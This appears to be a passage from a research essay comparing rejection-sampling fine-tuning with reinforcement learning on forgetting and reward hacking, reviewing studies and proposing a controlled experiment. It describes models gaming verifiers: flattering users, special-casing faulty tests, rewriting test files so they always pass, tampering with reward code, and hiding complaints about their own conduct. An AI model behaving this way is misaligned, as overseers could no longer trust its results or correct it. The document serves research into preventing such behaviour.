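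A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fit all the training methods and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. For language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the digit labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the original network's own predictions. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

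Ordinary RFT seems to cause more forgetting than the projection argument from the same paper would suggest. By that argument, the original model's accepted samples follow the closest distribution to the model that always passes, so training on one saved file of them should cause very little forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried this and found much more forgetting than with GRPO at similar gains on the new task. They also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

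A likely reason is that the projection argument assumes an exact fit to the whole distribution, while in practice the model trains repeatedly on a limited number of answers and may start to memorize them. A learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes.

Drawing new samples at the start of each pass largely solved the problem. In tests on two Qwen models, this form of RFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of supervised training on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, with mild or no forgetting. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends borrowing fresh sampling from reinforcement learning to help supervised fine-tuning generalize. Fresh samples once per pass seem enough to prevent most forgetting, though three rounds were not enough for RFT to match GRPO's accuracy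 on the counting task.

With cross-entropy loss throughout, forgetting was severe when a model trained on another model's answers, still substantial on one saved set of its own samples, and slight on fresh samples. These results count against a general claim that the supervised loss disturbs a model less. Supervised training on well-chosen labels caused the least forgetting of all, so reinforcement learning is not inherently gentler either. Training only on successes does not always keep a model closer to its starting point. Early in training, RAFT++'s KL divergence from the original model grew faster than GRPO's.

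### Why these results are not safety results

These experiments measure accuracy, variety and forgetting, none of which is a good substitute for safety. A model can solve more problems and still deceive its users. More variety doesn't reliably mean more or less safety either, since the variety in the program-writing example includes the hack. Training on failures alone would preserve both that hack and the correct program, because the verifier accepts both.

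Low forgetting is closer to a safety property, because fine-tuning can erode a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their unrelated tasks for this reason. But their main measure averages these two with three other tasks, so a 10-point fall on one safety dataset would not show up if the other four scores rose by 2.5 points each. Low forgetting also preserves bad habits, so a model that flattered its users before training on Countdown will probably flatter them afterwards.

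The verifiers in these experiments also left little room for reward hacking. Most of them compared a final answer with a known correct one, so the main way to cheat was to reach the right number through bad reasoning. None of the experiments tested a coding agent that can open its own test file, which would have many more ways to cheat.

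## Whether a cross-entropy loss prevents reward hacking

Testing whether a cross-entropy loss protects against reward hacking requires a verifier that a model can fool and a separate way to recognize genuine successes. Several groups have run such experiments since 2023. The results show that supervised training on filtered samples can teach a model to hack, but they are much weaker evidence on whether policy gradient would have taught it to hack more.

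### SuperHF and its KL penalty

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct claim that supervised training resists reward hacking. The researchers wanted to replace PPO, which they considered unstable and prone to such hacking. In their method, a 7-billion-parameter model writes a batch of answers (16, for example), a reward model picks the best, and the model takes one training step on that answer before sampling again. The loss is cross-entropy plus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

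They looked for reward hacking by measuring the similarity between a model's answers to different prompts. Some of their models had collapsed into stock phrases that the reward model scored highly, such as apologies, irrelevant platitudes, and claims to belong to a big technology company's support team.

Two of the paper's runs differed only in the KL penalty. The model trained without it reached the highest rewards but gave very similar answers to every prompt. Adding the penalty lowered rewards slightly and kept the answers almost as varied as the original model's. As the paper points out, expert iteration uses the loss without the penalty, so the run that collapsed was RFT with fresh samples and a best-of-several filter. In this experiment, the cross-entropy loss did not prevent collapse without the KL penalty.

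PPO training normally penalizes KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the trained model and π₀ the original. SuperHF penalizes the reverse, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which punishes a loss of variety more. If SuperHF does collapse less than PPO, the direction of the penalty could be the reason.

Another weakness of the comparison with PPO is that PPO hardly worked, even though Mukobi and colleagues spent months and hundreds of runs tuning it. In sweeps over training settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward, compared with 85.4% for SuperHF. Because PPO so rarely raised the reward, these runs are a poor test of how it behaves at high reward.

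The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers. SuperHF ranked first of eight models when it started from an instruction-tuned model. It did worse when it started from the base model, as did both PPO models, and the researchers suspect that all three had over-optimized the reward. Measuring similarity between answers would also miss many hacks, because a program that hard-codes the expected outputs looks different for every task.

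### Expert iteration on tasks that reward hacking

In 2024, researchers tested expert iteration on tasks where the highest-scoring answer was a bad one. They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on text from GPT-4 to teach it to reason in a private scratchpad and to be helpful without regard to harm. In each of 15 rounds of expert iteration, the model then wrote five answers to each of 400 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. In one of the four training tasks, an answer scored a point if it agreed with a story character's belief, even if events the character had not seen made that belief false.

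The model then hacked 2.6 times as often, on average, on four kinds of task absent from training. The rate rose by 19 percentage points on a task where the model chose between a sound program and a string of if-statements that passed a faulty test, but by only 1 point on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about its own conduct. In its scratchpad, the model also reasoned more often about what its reader believed and how someone would score its answer.

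The 15 rounds used no policy-gradient code and no examples from outside the model, yet the model learned to hack and also hacked on new tasks. This refutes the claim that an imitation loss prevents either. Weak selection in each round didn't prevent them either. Training on the best of five answers can make that answer at most five times as likely in a fully fitted round, but over 15 rounds the limit grows to about 30 billion times, and it never applied to the new tasks.

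The experiment had no PPO arm, so it can't show which method produces more hacking. The tasks were simple multiple-choice questions. Every training prompt rewarded the bad answer, whereas a real training set would reward honest work on most prompts. The first fine-tuning stage may also have weakened the model's resistance.

Hacking learned through supervised training on someone else's hacks can spread in the same way. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a post on GPT-4.1 models, reports that fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the hacking transfer.

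Results also depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Getting Qwen 3 models to hack with reinforcement learning was harder than expected. In the supervised experiments, GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. A comparison of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 with supervised training on GPT-OSS could easily make this difference between models look like an effect of the loss.

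### The same loss with a different way of sampling

If the loss determined which hacks a model learns, changing how the samples are drawn should make little difference. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) changed the sampling but kept the loss. They trained GPT-4o-mini on a series of tasks that it could pass only by cheating, first through flattery and later by falsifying a checklist. A final task, used only for testing, gave the model access to the code that computed its reward.

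They compared two ways of producing training samples with the same budget of output tokens:

- **Single attempts.** The model tried each task once, and the successful attempts went into the training file.
- **Attempts with reflection.** The model had up to five attempts. After each failure, it saw its reward, wrote down how it might do better, and tried again with all of this in view. The attempt that succeeded went into the file.

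Both groups of models then had one attempt at each test task, with no reflection. No model trained on single attempts tampered with its reward function, but models trained on attempts with reflection did so in two of three runs, though very rarely.

Reflection changes which answers reach the filter. In 10,000 single attempts at one of the checklist tasks, the untrained GPT-4o-mini never cheated successfully. With reflection, it cheated successfully in 2% of its series of attempts. The filter can only select answers that the model writes, so this hack would have stayed out of the training file if the model had made only single attempts.

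Although the two methods had the same budget, the comparison between them is not fully controlled. McKee-Reid and colleagues stopped a run when a task produced fewer than ten successes, which ended two of the three single-attempt runs after the second task. The models trained with reflection were therefore trained on more kinds of cheating, which may account for some of the difference. Three runs per method is also very few for such a rare behaviour. The result is still evidence against the view that the loss makes training safe, since every run used the same loss.

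### Hacking after training on honest answers

In 2025, researchers increased hacking with a training file that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so only a program that special-cased that test could pass them all. When they sampled answers with an added instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, the model hacked 28% of the time.

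They drew ten answers to each problem, kept one that was not a hack, and checked the resulting 146 examples by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers without the instruction in the prompt. After training, the model hacked more on new problems of the same kind than it had before. When they kept the instruction in the prompt, training on honest answers reduced hacking, as one would expect.

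Removing the instruction breaks the on-policy condition, which requires the samples to come from the distribution that training updates. Let x be the problem, e the added instruction, R(y) = 1 if an answer is honest, and pₑ the probability of an honest answer when the model sees both x and e. The average update is

Σ (R(y) π(y | x, e) / pₑ) ∇ log π(y | x)

If the instruction e stays in the prompt during training, the samples come from π(y | x, e) and the gradient acts on the same distribution. The sum then equals ∇ log pₑ, so a small step makes honest answers more likely. If the instruction is removed, the gradient acts on π(y | x) instead, and this is no longer guaranteed. Even an unfiltered file would then have a nonzero average gradient, which would train the model to behave as if it had been told to pass the tests at any cost.

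Honest answers can carry this influence. Suppose, for example, that a model hacks 40% of the time when its reasoning dwells on the tests and 2% of the time otherwise. With the ordinary prompt, it dwells on the tests in 10% of its answers, so it hacks 5.8% of the time. With the instruction, it dwells on them in 70% of its answers and hacks about 29% of the time. After the researchers delete the hacks, 59% of the remaining answers still dwell on the tests. If fine-tuning teaches the model to dwell on the tests that often but doesn't change how often each kind of reasoning leads to a hack, the model will hack 24% of the time.

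A model that reproduced the file exactly would never hack, because every answer in the file ends honestly. The increase in hacking therefore depends on training changing the model's reasoning more than its final decision. One reader of the study suggested that this happens because the model starts with fairly weak habits of reasoning but a strong habit of acting on its reasoning. The data partly fit this explanation, since half of the reasoning in the file mentioned the tests and about a third stated an intention to pass them.

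The same explanation accounts for why training other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In the example, training pulls the share of test-focused reasoning towards 59%, which raises it for a model that starts at 10% and lowers it for one that starts at 90%. In every model, though, leaving the instruction out led to more hacking than leaving it in.

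Readers proposed several other explanations:

- **Missed hacks.** A language model had judged which answers were hacks, and it could have made mistakes. The researchers found two or three in their manual check and removed them. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
- **Selection of problems.** The filter might mostly keep problems on which hacking is unnatural, where talking about the tests is as close to a hack as an answer can get. Keeping one honest answer per problem limits this effect, because a problem drops out only if all ten answers are hacks.
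- **Hidden signals.** A model can sometimes pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it, if a similar model wrote the text. The effect on other models suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, though it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.
- **Ordinary distillation.** Developers already train models on answers written under a special prompt so that the prompt becomes unnecessary. On this reading, the surprising part is only that the effect survived the filter.

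Turner, who advised the researchers, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an answer. Another reader replied that the experiment shows something narrower, because the suspicious reasoning was part of the text, and a loss that raises the probability of the text was bound to make such reasoning more common. Fine-tuning on the programs without the reasoning would help to distinguish these views. The researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test but had not run it.

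This mechanism is not specific to a cross-entropy loss. Policy gradient would have the same problem if it sampled with one prompt and computed updates with another. Later experiments reversed the contrast by sampling with a prompt that discouraged bad behaviour more than the training prompt did, and the models hacked less.

### Rare hacks that grow under reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can also leave a model that rarely hacks but learns to hack quickly in the next stage. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a puzzle in which the model must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always succeeds. The researchers can separately check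 the answer against the original puzzle, so they know which passes are honest.

Of about 16,000 solutions collected from o4-mini, a stronger model, the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. Models fine-tuned on all 15,599 solutions hacked at a rate close to zero. After further training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96% of the time. Neither model learned to hack when trained with GRPO alone.

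The supervised stage only copied a small flaw, and reinforcement learning turned it into the model's main behaviour, but this doesn't establish that imitation is safer, because the two stages applied very different amounts of selection. The filter before fine-tuning accepted about 97% of the solutions, so it could raise the share of hacks by only about 3% of its original value. GRPO then selected among new samples for hundreds of steps. Khalifa and colleagues did not continue with repeated rounds of RFT from the fine-tuned model, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of selection.

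A second experiment used fine-tuning files of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking generally started earlier under GRPO when the file contained more hacks. For Qwen2.5-3B, the final hacking rate was about 19% with the 5% file and around 45% to 52% with the other two. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate reached roughly 80% with all three files, and the share of hacks affected only how quickly it got there.

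Two of eight models learned to hack from GRPO alone, without the contaminated file. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target to a number it could reach, whereas the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test. The supervised stage seems to have taught a particular way of cheating. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even though its fine-tuning data contained the same 1.2% of hacks.

In the program-writing example, which has only one prompt, small steps favour whichever accepted answer is already more common, so it is puzzling that such a rare hack could win. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines what happens when many prompts share parameters. The researchers trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems and had the verifier accept one wrong answer to each. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in some versions and the same for many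 problems in others.

Each problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability, both on that problem and, through the shared parameters, on others. Each problem that rejects the answer lowers its probability. As a rough rule, the answer spreads if the problems that accept it hold a share of its total probability larger than the current pass rate. A hack that works on every problem meets this condition until the model passes every time.

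At the start of this experiment, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, and 16% were wrong when the same wrong answer passed on every problem. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

Rewriting the test file works on every Countdown puzzle, while honest solutions differ from puzzle to puzzle. This could explain how a 1% hack overtook the honest solutions, although it does not explain Llama-3.1-8B's resistance. Li and colleagues did not study Countdown-Code and used only policy-gradient methods, but RFT with fresh samples has the same average gradient, so it should show the same pattern.

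Training thoroughly on saved files of accepted answers might turn out differently. Suppose a model solves a puzzle honestly 60% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time. If RFT fits the accepted answers exactly, hacks rise to 1.6% of the model's answers after one round and stay there. But on a puzzle that the model can't solve, the hack is the only accepted answer, and the model may learn to use it on other puzzles too. We can't tell from the algebra which effect is larger.

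### A condition for the growth of hacking

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for hacks to gain on correct answers under policy gradient. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average gradients of log π(y) over correct answers, hacks and failures. For very small steps, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers grows at the rate

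p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it increases with q because hacks that are already common account for more of the reward gradient. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if raising the probability of correct answers relative to failures also raises the probability of hacks relative to correct answers.

In the program-writing example, the first term is −1 and the second is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The rate is 0.25 × 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.1125, so the correct program gains on the hack. With one logit per answer, the hack gains only if it makes up more than half of the accepted answers. Shared parameters can change this, and in one of the simulations by Moya and colleagues, hacks with a starting share of only 30% gained.

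For a single prompt, RFT with fresh samples only rescales this rate, so whenever the condition predicts that the hacked share will grow under REINFORCE, it predicts the same under RFT.

They also ran GRPO on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After supervised fine-tuning, the model produced a mixture of correct answers, hacks and failures. During GRPO, the approval rate rose while correctness fell. At the end, the verifier approved 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct, so about 98% of the accepted answers were hacks.

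These hacks were common from the start because the researchers put as many hacks as correct answers into the fine-tuning data. The experiment therefore shows how an established hack takes over, but not how a rare one does. It has no RFT arm, but adding one would be a good test, because exact fitting should leave the share of hacks among accepted answers unchanged.

Checking a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and using the results to discourage hacks during GRPO reversed the trend. The model then answered correctly 95.2% of the time.

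### The closest comparison so far

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same partly hacked model. They hid the correct answer in each prompt, disguised as an ID number in the maths problems, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning. They stopped before the model came to rely almost completely on the hidden answer. From that point, they sampled new answers, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them. In a second run, they continued the reinforcement learning without intervention.

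True accuracy counts answers that stay correct when the researchers replace the hint with a wrong one. The other columns show accuracy with the correct hint in place.

| Training | Maths, true | Maths, with hint | Code, true | Code, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without intervention | 5.7% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 81.9% |
| RFT on randomly chosen correct answers | 32.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 54.6% |
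| RFT on correct answers that passed a hack detector | 37.1% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 32.8% |

On maths, RFT did far less damage than continued reinforcement learning. But the researchers were testing their hack detector, and they did not match the two methods on amount of training or number of times sampled. RFT used one saved set of answers, while reinforcement learning kept sampling from a model that hacked more and more. On code, true accuracy fell by about the same amount under both, though the RFT model depended less on the hint.

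The two RFT rows make a cleaner comparison because they use the same loss and differ in which answers the researchers kept. On code, the detector raised true accuracy from 15.9% to 23.3% and greatly reduced reliance on the hint. This is good evidence that the filter matters, but it doesn't show what effect the loss has.

None of these studies changes only the loss while keeping the samples, the verifier and the amount of training fixed, and there seems to be no published study that does. Xiong and colleagues came close when they compared RAFT++ with REINFORCE, but they measured accuracy on maths problems with an answer key, which left little opportunity for reward hacking.

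### The missing experiment

Taken literally, the experiment would be pointless. With the same samples and the same scaling, REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and RFT that keeps every accepted answer would compute the same numbers, and any difference in hacking would be a bug. A useful experiment has to vary the things that usually come with each method, one at a time. The two most important are how the method treats failures and how often it draws new samples:

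| | New samples before every step | New samples every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures deleted** | REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, or RFT in small steps | Ordinary RFT |
| **Failures penalized** | REINFORCE with a baseline | REINFORCE with a baseline and capped importance weights |

All four versions would start from the same model and use the same prompts, verifier, sampling settings and number of samples. They would leave out clipping and KL penalties and treat answer length the same way. A fifth run with standard GRPO would show how far the simplified versions are from normal practice.

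In the right-hand column, both methods can train on the same first file. After that file, or after the first step in the left-hand column, each model generates its own samples. Researchers can then keep the sampling rule the same for both models, but keeping the text the same would make it stale for at least one of them.

Countdown-Code would be a suitable environment because researchers can tell exactly which answers are honest. They should include one hack that works on every puzzle and another that works on only a few, since sharing parameters can help the first and suppress the second. The starting model also needs to produce both hacks at a known, low rate. To arrange this, researchers could follow *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers and added each of 14 flaws to 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples before starting GRPO.

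The RFT gradient can be larger by a factor of 1/p, so training each version for the same number of steps would not train them equally. Researchers should try several learning rates for every version and compare models that have reached the same pass rate, because the choice of learning rate could otherwise determine the result. When a wrong answer passed on only one problem, Li and colleagues found that it became rarer at their three lowest learning rates and more common at their two highest.

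Comparing hacking rates would also require many training runs. When one wrong answer was accepted on every problem, ten runs by Li and colleagues that differed only in random seed ended with hacking rates from 2% to 56%. About 1,500 test answers per model would usually be enough to distinguish a 5% hacking rate from 7.5%, but collecting more test answers can't make up for too few training runs.

The researchers should calculate the share of accepted answers that are hacks for each prompt, then average across prompts. Suppose hacks make up half of the accepted answers on hard prompts and none on easy ones. If training raises the pass rate mostly on the hard prompts, the overall share of hacks will rise even though the share on each prompt hasn't changed.

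The puzzles must stay difficult enough that some answers fail. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model quickly learned to satisfy a simple pass-or-fail check, and 137 of 150 training steps then provided no learning signal for its GRPO-like method. RFT would have kept training on the accepted answers, but fresh samples would have caused only random drift. A difference between the methods in such a run would be weak evidence about the loss.

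If deleting failures protects a model from reward hacking, the models in the top row should hack less than those below them at the same pass rate. If the sampling schedule matters more, the differences between columns should be larger than those between rows. For fresh samples, the identity implies the same average first step in both rows, but later steps could still diverge, because training only on successes tends to concentrate probability on whichever accepted answer becomes more likely than the others. That answer could be the hack or the honest solution, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with some starting models that produce the hack more often and others that produce the honest solution more often.
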